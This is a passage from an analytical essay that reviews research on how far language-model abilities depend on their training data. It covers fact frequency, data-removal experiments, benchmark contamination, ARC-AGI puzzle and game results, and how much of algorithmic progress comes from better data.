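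English accuracy also reached about 80% after 209 billion tokens and barely improved over the next 1.5 trillion, although by then the model had seen a typical fact about eight times as often. Perhaps few learnable facts were left. But the result is still a reason to interpret the logarithmic relation cautiously, because that relation compares common facts with rare ones inside one model. Showing a model every fact more often need not have the same effect as making a rare fact common.

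Frequency may matter partly because of how a network stores facts. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* reports that, in OLMo-7B and GPT-J, a simple form of storage depends strongly on how often the two halves of a fact occur together. In this form, roughly the same mathematical operation takes the network from France to Paris and from Japan to Tokyo. The paper reports this connection at every phase of pretraining.

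Recent work hasn't overturned the result for facts. Experiments in *NanoKnow* (2026) again found that models struggle to recall information that appears less often in their pretraining data. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) reviewed the literature and concluded that larger models perform better on average, but failures on rare knowledge persist.

### Removing the data

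Frequency could correlate with accuracy without causing it. The direct test is to delete some of the text, retrain the model from scratch and compare it with the original. Kandpal and colleagues did this with a model of 4.8 billion parameters. They took 100 trivia questions from each band of frequency and deleted every document relevant to any of them, which removed about 30% of the training text. The new model did much worse than the old one on questions that had originally had many relevant documents. Both models did badly on questions that had few, so accuracy there had little room to fall. The new model also trained for 30% fewer steps, which made it slightly worse in general but can't easily explain why the damage was concentrated on the well-documented facts.

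In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed a whole subject from training data. For safety, they wanted open models with little knowledge of biology relevant to weapons. They trained several models of 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each, some on the full text and some on text filtered to exclude documents that contained suspicious terms. The stronger filter removed about 8 to 9% of the documents, including many harmless ones.

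Multiple-choice tests can exaggerate what a model knows. On the standard test for this subject, which has four options per question, always choosing the longest answer gets 46% right. The researchers therefore also had the models rate each answer separately, without seeing the alternatives. In this format, the models trained on filtered data performed no better than chance, while their general knowledge and common-sense reasoning did not appear to decline.

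A model can appear to lack knowledge because later training has taught it to suppress that knowledge, in which case a little more training usually brings it back. Models whose training data had been filtered to remove a subject resisted about 300 million tokens of further training on it, more than ten times as much as models that had learned the material and then been trained to suppress it. The filtered models therefore seem to have lacked the knowledge. They could still read about the subject and use what they read, since they did well on questions about it when the prompt included a passage with the answer.

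According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), Rathi and Radford found that filtering a subject out of the training data reduced performance on it more in larger models. This is the opposite of what would happen if larger models were better at working out the missing subject from neighbouring ones. Their largest model had only 1.8 billion weights, so the result does not show what a leading model could reconstruct. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) adds that a developer could restore a removed subject reasonably efficiently by training the filtered model further.

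Removal experiments are rare because each one requires training a new model. The release of *Olmo 3* makes them easier. Its developers published the text the model trained on, along with a pool of 9 trillion tokens and a sample of 150 billion tokens for experiments that use less compute.

### When similar text does not help

The studies so far counted particular facts and numbers, but the coverage claim is about the broader class of tasks that resemble the training data. Yauney, Reif and Mimno (2023) tested this claim more directly in *Data Similarity is Not Enough to Explain Language Model Performance* by measuring how closely the text of a task resembles a model's training text.

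Similarity to the training data predicted performance well across languages. The researchers translated a simple classification task from English, which made up most of the training text, into other languages. The model did best on the English version, and its performance tended to fall gradually as they translated a larger share of each example. The task stayed the same, so its difficulty couldn't explain the fall.

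The relation disappeared across tasks. The researchers used BIG-bench Lite, a varied collection of reasoning and language tests, with three models and six measures of similarity, based on shared words, meaning, or how well a model predicted the text. None of the 30 correlations with accuracy was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Within a task, the questions a model got right were no closer to any training document than the questions it got wrong.

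This is weaker evidence against the coverage claim than it looks. The correction was strict, and one correlation of −0.67 failed it even though less similar tasks got lower scores, as expected. The measures of similarity also mostly disagreed with each other, so at least some of them must have missed what makes two tasks alike. Yauney and colleagues say they have not disproved the hypothesis. The models had at most 7 billion weights, and all the tasks may have been similar enough to the training text that the differences didn't matter.

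The coverage claim depends on similarity between tasks, and their best example shows that similarity between texts is a poor measure of it. A model can tell whether a forum post comes from a cycling forum or one on theoretical computer science, but it can only guess whether somebody wrote the post before or after noon. The posts resemble the training text equally well in both cases, but they contain little evidence of the time of day.

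*On the Effect of Pretraining Corpora on In-context Learning* (Shin, Lee and colleagues, 2022) compared models trained on different kinds of Korean text. Each model had 1.3 billion weights and trained for the same number of steps, so the models with little text went through it many times. The tests included sorting news headlines by topic and answering questions about passages from Korean Wikipedia, both with solved examples in the prompt.

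| Training text | Size in tokens | Headline topics (F1 score) | Passage questions (exact answers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blogs | 150 billion | 60.7 | 50.7% |
| News | 73 billion | 14.4 | 0.1% |
| Mixed collection | 5.9 billion | 43.3 | 30.2% |
| Encyclopedias | 1.7 billion | 28.0 | 0.7% |

When given solved examples in the prompt, the model trained only on news did badly at sorting news headlines, and a model trained on a mixed collection with less than a tenth as much text did far better. Yet without any examples, the news model had an F1 score of 48.0. This score runs from 0 to 100 and combines how many headlines of each topic the model finds with how often it is right when it names that topic. The news model had evidently learned a good deal about news topics but had not learned to pick up a task from examples. The variety of the text seems to matter more for that ability than the subject.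 Shin and colleagues also found that combining text from question-and-answer sites and encyclopedias could produce the ability even when neither source did so alone.

### Grammar

Grammar is the clearest exception to the frequency rule. In *Word Frequency Does Not Predict Grammatical Knowledge in Language Models*, Yu, Sie and colleagues (2020) tested hundreds of nouns in three early language models. For each noun, they made pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail, such as "the zombie walks" and "the zombie walk", and checked whether the model gave the correct one a higher probability. In some of the ten tests, another noun came between the subject and the verb, as in "the cat next to the boys jumps".

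How often a noun occurred in the training text explained no more than 0.1% of the variation in the models' performance. On average, the models did as well with nouns that occurred about 100 times as with nouns that occurred a million times. They also learned invented nouns such as "wug" from a handful of sentences. Different models did consistently better with some nouns than with others, so something about the training text other than frequency affected performance.

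A model that has learned that singular subjects take singular verbs doesn't need to relearn the rule for each noun. It only has to learn that "zombie" is singular, and a few sentences are enough for that. An enormous number of English sentences follow the rule, so the training data covers the grammar very well even if it has few examples of a particular noun. A defender of the coverage claim can fairly object that Yu and colleagues counted examples of each noun rather than examples of the rule.

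The exception also has limits. *Language Model Behavior* (Chang and Bergen, 2023), a survey of over 250 studies, reports that models are worse at subject-verb agreement in more complex or infrequent examples. A model can apparently learn a rule and still apply it less reliably in unusual sentences.

### Stating the answer or showing the method

A model's performance can rise with the amount of related training text without the model repeating that text. In *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024) examined these two effects separately. They matched phrases in a question with phrases in its answer, such as a French phrase and its English translation, and counted the training documents containing both. In Pythia models above a certain size, performance generally rose with this count in translation, trivia, school mathematics and MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects.

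They then turned the counts into probabilities. If $C(s_x)$ is the number of times the question's phrase occurs and $C(s_x, s_y)$ the number of times it occurs in the same document as the answer's phrase, the training text suggests that the answer's phrase should follow with probability

$$P(s_y \mid s_x) = \frac{C(s_x, s_y)}{C(s_x)}$$

A model that mostly reproduces its training text should rank phrases in the same order as this formula. For trivia, the rank correlation with the model's own probabilities was above 0.35 and grew with model size. The correlation was weaker for MMLU and fell as models grew. It was not significant for translation or school mathematics, and larger models produced more translations whose phrase pairs never occurred in the training text. More relevant text improved translation without making the model follow the text's frequencies. The mathematics result is less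 informative because these models solved under 5% of the problems, so the researchers had to score how closely the working resembled a correct solution.

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for the documents behind individual answers. Ideally, they would have deleted one document at a time and retrained the model, but with millions of documents that is impossible. They estimated the effect with an influence function:

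$$I(x) = -\nabla f(\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(x,\theta)$$

The gradient $\nabla L(x,\theta)$ describes how training on document $x$ pushes the model's weights $\theta$. The matrix $H$ describes how the overall training loss curves around those weights, which determines how far they would move. The gradient $\nabla f(\theta)$ describes how that movement changes the log-probability of the model's answer. A high score means the document made the answer more likely. The researchers applied the method to two models, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights, and 5 million of their pretraining documents. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 simple math questions, writing out its steps for the math.

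For factual questions, the answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents in 55% of cases for the smaller model and 30% for the larger one, which was asked more obscure questions. For mathematical questions, the answer appeared there in 7.4% of cases for the smaller model and never for the larger. Some of the answers and intermediate steps were elsewhere in the 5 million documents, but they had little influence.

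The influential documents often showed how to solve the problem. When a model calculated the slope of a line between two points, they included JavaScript that computes a slope and a textbook exercise with the formula. For the larger model, a document of this kind was among the 100 most influential for all 20 slope questions. A document that helped with one slope question tended to help with others that used different numbers, whereas answers to different factual questions mostly relied on different documents. Code was especially influential for mathematics, as were posts from the Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites.

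The study covered a small sample of the pretraining text, 2.5 billion tokens, so the models might have relied on rare documents outside it that contained the exact answers. Ruis and colleagues think this is unlikely, because the influential documents were plainly relevant and similar-looking questions that required no reasoning mostly did not show the same pattern. The mathematics was also very easy, and they chose question types that the models already answered correctly at least 80% of the time. The result shows that a model can learn a method from text and apply it to new numbers, but not how often it does so on harder problems.

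GPT-J's accuracy in multiplication depended on how common the numbers were, but it had to give the product immediately, which favours products it has seen. The later models wrote out their steps and could apply a method one piece at a time. This difference probably explains why the findings seem to conflict, though the models also differed in other ways.

A model can learn a method from examples outside the subject in which it will use it. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) reports that models learned language, code and mathematics better if they first trained on abstract data produced by simple procedures, which contains no facts about these subjects. The models seem to learn reusable operations from this data and then gain knowledge from ordinary text.

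The coverage claim is therefore strongest for recall and for differences between languages, where the amount of relevant text predicts performance well and deleting the text removes the knowledge. It is weaker for grammar and procedures, because one rule applies to many cases and a model can learn it from text about other cases. For those skills, it would be better to measure the amount of data that demonstrates the methods a task requires than the amount about the task itself. This is much harder to count, because a proof, a program and a forum answer can use the same method with hardly a word in common.

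## How well models handle tasks unlike their training data

Common tasks are often easier than rare ones, so a model that does well at common tasks may only be doing well at easy ones. A better test keeps difficulty the same and changes only how familiar the task is. If a model solves ordinary chess problems but fails when one rule is changed, its skill is probably tied to the games in its training text. If it can still solve them under the new rule, it has learned something more general.

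### Rarity and difficulty

Cunningham's *The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs*, a draft essay from April 2026, turns this idea into a prediction. It classifies tasks by how difficult they are and by how rarely they come up in human society, and so in training data. The theory assumes that language models have more training data than people do but are worse at generalising from it. Rarity, relative to difficulty, should therefore matter more for a model's success than for a person's. For example, a typical person might be somewhat better at chess than at "chmess", which is chess with the rules tweaked, while a typical language model should be far better at chess.

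One way to write the prediction is with a standard statistical formula for the probability of success $P$:

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = \alpha - \beta\,(\text{rarity}) - \gamma\,(\text{difficulty})$$

If the theory is right, the ratio $\beta/\gamma$ is larger for models than for people. The ratio can be above zero for people too, so a test needs human scores. Suppose people solve 70% of some chess puzzles and 60% of the matching chmess puzzles, while a model solves 95% and 55%. The model's score drops by 40 points and the human score by 10, so only the difference of about 30 points is evidence for the theory. Without the human scores, the model's whole drop could be due to chmess being harder than it looks.

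Cunningham also uses the theory to explain why a model that beats another on one benchmark usually beats it on others. The large developers collect similar training data, so the same tasks are familiar to all their models. This pattern is weak support for the theory, because it would also appear if models differed only in general ability.

The theory's exception for rare tasks that split into common ones is reasonable. Hardly anyone has asked for the product of 132 and 832 together with the capital of Bolivia, but each half of the question is ordinary, and recent models can separate the two. However, chmess also splits into common tasks, such as reading rules, listing legal moves and looking a few moves ahead. If the exception allows any amount of splitting, the theory predicts success at almost everything. It makes a clearer prediction about tasks where the solver has to discover the parts,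 unlike the Bolivia question, which states them.

### Familiar tasks with something changed

McCoy and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, derived similar predictions from how developers train language models. A system that learns to predict internet text should be sensitive to the statistics of that text, even in tasks where those statistics are irrelevant. It should do worse on a rare task than on an equally complex common one. Even when a task has exactly one right answer, the system should do better if that answer is a likely piece of text. The probability of the input should also matter, but less.

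Shift ciphers make a good test. They replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. The procedure is the same for a shift of 12 as for a shift of 13, but a shift of 12 is rare, while people on internet forums have long used a shift of 13 to hide spoilers and punchlines.

To see why the probability of the answer could matter, suppose a coded word stands for a rare word but the model can't quite rule out a common one that looks similar. By Bayes' rule, the odds in favour of the rare word are

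$$\frac{P(\text{rare}\mid\text{code})}{P(\text{common}\mid\text{code})} = \frac{P(\text{code}\mid\text{rare})}{P(\text{code}\mid\text{common})}\times\frac{P(\text{rare})}{P(\text{common})}$$

A perfect decoder would give the common word no chance of having produced this code, so the first ratio on the right would be infinite and the words' frequencies wouldn't matter. Suppose instead that the model decodes imprecisely, so the first ratio is only 9, and that the common word occurs 50 times as often in text. The odds for the rare word, which is the right answer, are then 9 to 50, a probability of about 15%. If the model works letter by letter and raises the first ratio to 1,000, the probability rises to 95%, so more careful decoding reduces the effect of word frequency but doesn't quite remove it.

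The follow-up study, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?* (2024), found much the same pattern in o1, OpenAI's 2024 reasoning model. o1 did much better than earlier models on many of the tasks, especially on rare variants of common ones, but it was still sensitive to the probability of the answer. The rarity of the task had much less effect than before, though it still mattered when the researchers made the tasks harder. o1 also used more tokens on rare tasks, much as a person would probably need more time with an unfamiliar cipher.

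*Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) tested models on counterfactual tasks, which keep a familiar task but change one of its assumptions. One example is arithmetic in base 9, where 15 + 6 makes 22 because the carry comes at nine instead of ten. Memorized base-10 sums don't help here, but anyone who understands carrying can adjust.

The models, including GPT-4, did substantially worse on the changed versions, and asking them to reason step by step did not close the gap. The researchers also tested whether each model had understood the changed condition. GPT-4 usually had, so misunderstanding can't explain most of its drop. But the models still did better than random guessing in most cases, which suggests that they had learned part of a general method in addition to getting a lot of practice at the usual version. GPT-4 is also an old model, and o1's results show that the drop in performance on rare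 tasks can shrink quickly.

### Near-duplicates in the training data

These experiments rely on the researchers' sense of what is rare. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) instead searched Olmo 3's published training data for the contents of well-known benchmarks.

Developers usually remove test questions from training data by searching for shared strings of words. This misses semantic duplicates, which are training items that share no wording with a test item but would teach a model to solve it. For instance, one test problem asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and the training data contains a function that does this with different code and variable names.

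The search had two steps. An embedding model first turned each text into a vector $a$, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The measure of closeness between two texts is the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

The researchers did this for all the data from the later training stages and a random 1% of the pretraining text, about 260 gigabytes in total. For each test item, they took up to 100 of its closest matches in each dataset and had a language model judge which were real duplicates. They compared the model's judgments with their own labels on 190 pairs. The model wrongly accepted at most 5.5% of the non-duplicates but missed almost a third of one kind of duplicate, so the true numbers of duplicates are probably higher than reported.

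Every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, had at least one semantic duplicate. 76% of the problems from the programming contest site CodeForces also had one, and the easier problems were more likely to. The best standard filter would have removed only 6.5% of the duplicates the search found. The researchers also found about half of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, copied word for word in the reinforcement learning data. The Olmo team has since fixed that error.

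To test whether duplicates affect scores, researchers split each benchmark in half, trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of one half, and tested it on both halves and on a different benchmark from roughly the same field. The table gives accuracy in per cent for MBPP, a set of Python problems, and MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning about short stories. The related benchmark for MBPP is HumanEval, which also consists of Python problems, and the one for MuSR is a set of detective mysteries.

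| Benchmark | Extra training | Half used for duplicates | Other half | Related benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | None | 66.0 (both halves) | | 28.3 |
| MuSR | Exact copies | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| MuSR | Semantic duplicates | 85.8 | 86.2 | 29.3 |
| MBPP | None | 46.4 (both halves) | | 55.3 |
| MBPP | Exact copies | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| MBPP | Semantic duplicates | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |

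The model improved as much on the half of MuSR it had not trained on as on the half it had, so it evidently learned how to do this kind of puzzle. It did not improve on the detective mysteries, and Spiesberger and colleagues call this pattern shallow generalisation. But random guessing gets about 24% on those mysteries and Olmo 3 got 28%, so the test may have been too hard to show an improvement.

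Training on exact copies of MBPP problems helped the model little beyond those problems, but training on semantic duplicates raised its HumanEval score by almost 12 points. That is fairly broad generalisation, at least within short Python problems. On ZebraLogic, semantic duplicates had almost no effect, and one version lowered the score. Even for one small model, then, the experiments don't support a single answer to how narrowly it generalises.

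Training on the non-duplicate texts closest to MuSR's questions barely changed accuracy. This supports judging similarity by the method a problem needs rather than by its wording or topic.

In a more realistic experiment, the researchers mixed in semantic duplicates at their estimated natural rate, about 4 in 10,000 training examples for each test item. Three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the unseen half of MuSR than they did when trained without duplicates. For Olmo 3, part of the gap arose because the model trained without duplicates got worse during training. The experiment duplicated 125 items at once, so one in twenty training examples came from MuSR-like puzzles, a large share for a single kind of task. Spiesberger and colleagues conclude that benchmark gains are real but partly shallow.

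### Puzzles and games built to be new

Another approach is to write tasks that nobody has seen. François Chollet, an AI researcher, did this in 2019 with a set of puzzles now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, and none requires language or specialist knowledge. Two people who tried the private puzzles scored 97% and 98% (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026, *ARC Prize 2025*). ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, has the same format, but its puzzles take people about ten times as long.

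The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, states in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that even the newest base models, which have only been pretrained, still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026. Scores rose sharply when developers built models that reason at length before answering. This is some of the best evidence for the coverage claim as applied to imitation alone, since base models are trained on far more text than any person reads and still have trouble with puzzles that people solve in about 30 seconds.

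Finished models get very different results. In November 2026, ARC Prize listed GPT-6.2 at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, and Claude Fable 5.2 at 98.5% and 93.8%.

The newest version, ARC-AGI-3, replaces the puzzles with small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, has a few possible actions, and gets no instructions or stated goal. The designers left out letters, numbers, recognisable objects and conventions such as green for "go". To check that the games differed, they looked for any single program that solved two of them and was less than half as long as two separate solutions, which would mean the games were probably too alike. The private games, which determine the official scores, are harder than the 25 public ones and deliberately unlike them.

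A model's score on each level depends on how many actions it takes, $a$, compared with a human baseline, $h$:

$$S = \min\!\left(1.15,\ \frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

A model that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count more toward a game's score, which can't exceed 100%.

When ARC-AGI-3 was released in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. By 24 July, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported a record of 30.2%. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 99.9%. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives lower scores for the November models under the foundation's standard harness.

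| Model | Standard harness | Best listed score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Under the standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it writes between moves. GPT-6 Astra's higher score came from a harness that also preserved its hidden reasoning. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes an earlier case in which GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% once it could keep its reasoning and summarise long histories. So at least some of the early failure was due to forgetting, which has little to do with how unfamiliar the games were. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepted general-purpose settings like these as fair if developers report them along with the cost.

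### Preparing for the format

A new puzzle can still come in a familiar format. When Chollet and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, a Google model, their prompt contained grids of numbers and mentioned neither ARC nor colours. Yet in its reasoning the model referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC puzzles use for those numbers, so its training data must have contained a good deal about ARC.

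To prepare for ARC, a developer can have a model write and solve thousands or millions of similar puzzles, check the solutions automatically and train on the successful reasoning. A puzzle in the private test set may then be new but closely resemble many puzzles in the training data. Chollet and colleagues believe that something like this has happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, whether deliberately or not, but they can't tell how much it raised scores.

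The private games in ARC-AGI-3 make this harder, but developers can still train models on other puzzle games. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* covers a dispute about whether Anthropic did this with Opus 5. Guanghan Ning tested the model on Witness, a private set of interactive puzzles. Its improvement over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, was far smaller there than on ARC-AGI-3. On a puzzle with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move. On a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8.

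Ning thinks this is consistent with training on data specific to the genre, though Witness can't show what data Anthropic used. Greg Kamradt, who helped create ARC-AGI-3, replied that the results don't rule out broader gains in reasoning. The lookup-table theory predicts the drop on the unfamiliar combination, but a result from one game is weak evidence, and stronger models have come out since.

Training on other games also can't teach a model the rules of a private game, so the model has to try actions, guess what they do, work out the goal and plan. A defender of the coverage claim can reply that every game breaks down into familiar parts, such as mazes and moving obstacles. Cunningham's exception is similar, but here nobody tells the player what the parts are. If the claim is broadened to include such games, it no longer predicts that models will fail on unfamiliar ones.

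Some much smaller systems have solved ARC puzzles without any human text. Chollet and colleagues describe CompressARC, a network whose 76,000 weights start at random values and which trains only on the puzzle it is trying to solve. It solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles. Large models may solve these puzzles quite differently, but this result shows that a network can find some of the rules without training on other, similar puzzles.

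GPT-6 Astra's results don't show that it can handle every kind of unfamiliar task. ARC Prize points out that the games, unlike most of the world, have fixed mechanics and definite goals, and it does not consider the result proof of general intelligence. The next version of its benchmark, ARC-AGI-4, should appear in early 2027 and is meant to test whether models can come up with new ideas.

### How people do on unfamiliar tasks

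People also do worse when a familiar task changes. Most adults would add more slowly in base 9, and a driver who moves to a country where people drive on the other side of the road makes mistakes for a while. A drop in a model's score is therefore poor evidence of mere copying unless people's scores drop less after the same change, or recover with less practice.

ARC-AGI-3 allows a direct comparison between models and people because the foundation tested about 500 members of the public. The foundation says humans can solve every game, by which it means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. OpenAI estimates from the game logs that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public set. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among people who completed it, so it excludes those who got stuck.

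GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than this baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. In these games, at least, unfamiliarity no longer puts the best models at a disadvantage to ordinary people. Before the launch, the foundation had wrongly expected models to need much more exploration than people, even in games the models solved.

People are still much cheaper. At high reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra cost $18,817 to run on the 55 private games used to test commercial models, or about $340 per game. The human testers earned roughly $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one they finished.

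The comparison also leaves out what models and people learned before the game began. Models have trained on trillions of tokens of text and had an unknown amount of practice at other puzzles, while most people have read far less. The results are therefore evidence against the idea that models can't handle new tasks, but not against Cunningham's premise that models need more data than people to reach the same breadth of skill.

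### Training on text from before a chosen year

A developer could test how well a model handles problems unlike its training data by training it only on text written before 1900 and asking it to work out something that scientists discovered later. As long as no later text was included by mistake, the answer could not be in the training data, however similarity was measured. This would be a cleaner test than any benchmark for models trained on the modern internet.

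If a model trained only on text from before 1900 made a later discovery, that would be strong evidence against the coverage claim. Failure would be hard to interpret, because much less text survives from before 1900 than goes into a modern model, and the model might simply be too weak. A fair experiment would therefore also test it on problems of similar difficulty that people had solved before the cut-off. Success would need careful checking too, because modern editions of old books have introductions and footnotes that refer to later events, and scanned documents can carry the wrong date. The person asking also knows the answer, and choosing the right question can be a large part of making a discovery. Many discoveries were also close to earlier work, which is partly why several people sometimes made them independently.

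Any task involving something newer than a model's training data is a weaker version of the test. OpenAI gives the example of Slay the Spire 2, a card game released after GPT-5.6 Sol's training data ends. Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, showed the model beating one of the game's randomised daily challenges. But the game is a sequel, so the training data could have included a great deal about the original, and a single win doesn't establish a success rate. The open problems that models solved in 2026 are a harder version of the same test, because nobody had written down the solutions.

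## How much of the progress over time comes from better data

A model can owe nearly all of its ability to human text even if its latest improvement came from somewhere else. To find where improvements come from, researchers compare models from different years and divide the gain among training compute, learning algorithms and data. These categories overlap. The number of operations in pretraining is roughly

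$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ is the number of tokens. A model with 10 billion weights that reads a trillion tokens therefore takes about $6\times10^{22}$ operations. A developer who wants to use more compute has to train a larger model, give it more text, or do both, so some of the progress that researchers credit to compute comes from more data. Better data, as opposed to more of it, usually ends up in the figures for algorithms.

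### Why better data counts as algorithmic progress

Progress in algorithms is hard to observe directly, so researchers usually estimate it as whatever remains after they have accounted for compute. A 2026 review in Epoch AI's newsletter calls this remainder software progress. If the methods of 2019 take $C_{\text{old}}$ operations to reach some test score and the methods of 2025 take $C_{\text{new}}$, the efficiency gain is

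$$E = \frac{C_{\text{old}}}{C_{\text{new}}}$$

Suppose a better algorithm halves the compute needed for a given score, and better data then cuts the remaining compute to a quarter. $E$ is then 8. Someone who knows only each model's compute, score and release date can calculate the 8, but not the separate factors of 2 and 4. Researchers have traditionally called the whole factor algorithmic progress, which makes the entire eightfold gain sound like the result of a better way of learning.

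Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that a large part of the remainder comes from better data. Millidge compares Llama 2 (2023) with Qwen3 (2025), which performs far better despite a practically identical architecture and training setup. By Millidge's account, Llama 2 was trained mostly on random web pages, while Qwen3 was also trained on vast amounts of mathematics, code and quiz questions that suit the benchmarks. Llama 2 probably has more knowledge of obscure material such as forum posts from 2008, which benchmarks don't test.

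Millidge compares this to the Flynn effect, the rise in IQ scores during the twentieth century. Changes in upbringing and schooling can produce such a rise without any change in innate ability. The argument rests on experience in the field rather than detailed measurements, as Millidge acknowledges. Millidge considers RLVR an exception because it is a real algorithmic advance, though one that depends heavily on data.

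### Splitting the gain

Byrnes sorts the remainder more finely in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), while disclaiming any expertise in training language models.

| Kind of improvement | Examples | Byrnes's estimate of its size |
|---|---|---|
| Core learning algorithm | New network designs, better training procedures | Less than 10× since 2018, apart from the Transformer |
| Handling long texts | Designs that use less memory | Probably very important, but hard to quantify |
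| Optimisation for particular hardware | Faster code, lower-precision arithmetic | Large at first, but with a ceiling |
| Data | Expert examples, distillation, filtering | Important, but of unknown size |
| Changes that efficiency doesn't capture | RLVR, human feedback, images, tools | Important, but not measurable as a saving in compute |

The Transformer is the network design behind today's language models. To check that these estimates are plausible, Byrnes applies them to nanochat, a small model by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. It matches GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019, on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. By Karpathy's figures, training GPT-2 cost about \$43,000 and training nanochat costs \$73, so the same performance became about 600 times cheaper in seven years. Byrnes suggests that the saving might break down as

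$$6 \times 5 \times 2.5 \times 8 = 600$$

Because the factors multiply, logarithms are the natural way to compare them.

| Source of the saving | Factor | Share of the total on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 | 28% |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 | 25% |
| Optimisation | 2.5 | 14% |
| Better data | 8 | 33% |

The factor for hardware has some support, since Epoch AI estimates that the amount of computation a dollar buys rises by 30% a year, and $1.3^7$ is about 6. The other three are guesses, chosen so that the product comes out right. If data had contributed a factor of 4 and learning algorithms a factor of 10, the product would be the same. Byrnes makes the data factor large because GPT-2 learned from web pages that people had linked to on Reddit, while nanochat learns from FineWeb-Edu, a much more carefully selected collection of educational text. This should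 help a lot on tests of reasoning and knowledge.

Instead of guessing, researchers could train the old and new recipes on both the old and new data, and measure how much compute each of the four combinations needs to reach the same score. Millidge had proposed such a test, and Patel and Han ran a version of it in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026). For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published model recipe and a public text collection. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, and the collections from a 9-billion-token copy of GPT-2's Reddit-linked pages to modern selections from the whole web. They trained models on combinations of recipe and collection, using up to $10^{19}$ operations. Patel and Han compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice, because comparing losses would have been unfair to models that had learned from different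 text.

Better data reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better model recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, data supplied about two thirds of the gain. Byrnes's guesses for a similar period, 8 for data and 5 for learning algorithms, were fairly close. The two improvements were largely independent, since the sum of a recipe effect and a data effect explained 88% of the variation in scores.

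Patel and Han give several reasons not to apply this ratio to leading models. Small models have little capacity, so the choice of training data matters a great deal, whereas a large model may do best with as much text as possible, even if much of it is poor. Strict filtering also leaves less text, and a large model would have to train on it dozens of times, which gives worse results than a bigger and less selective collection. Better recipes may also have helped mainly by letting developers use more compute, rather than by making training more efficient, because many of them stopped large training runs from failing or running out of memory. An experiment with a fixed amount of compute can't measure that benefit.

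The result still supports the imitation explanation at this scale, because the skill in the text comes from people. The eightfold or twelvefold improvement comes largely from developers getting better at choosing which web pages to train on, for example by training a second program to predict which text will improve a model.

### Why other estimates are much faster

Without the hardware factor, nanochat's saving is 100-fold in seven years, or about 1.9-fold a year. Patel and Han's two factors multiply to 44 in six years, also about 1.9-fold a year. Estimates for models in general are much higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) puts many benchmarks on a single scale and finds that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls about sixfold each year. Two other methods in the paper give about tenfold and twentyfold. Epoch AI's review gives a best guess of tenfold,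 with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50.

The data behind such estimates is thin, because developers rarely publish how much compute they used. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with roughly a fifth of the training compute. If that were the normal monthly rate, efficiency would improve by a factor of $5^{12}$, or about 244 million, in a year. Researchers can discard a result this absurd, but they could miss subtler errors. Ho and colleagues assumed that all developers have equally good methods at any one time, and a critic has argued that this assumption alone could make their estimated rate up to nine times too high.

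Even the moderate estimates are hard to explain by changes in algorithms alone. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a tenfold gain in efficiency each year would compound to about a millionfold. Their algorithms differ, but not obviously by enough to explain a gain that large. The review's author thinks most of it came from better data, and another part from algorithms whose advantage grows with the size of the training run.

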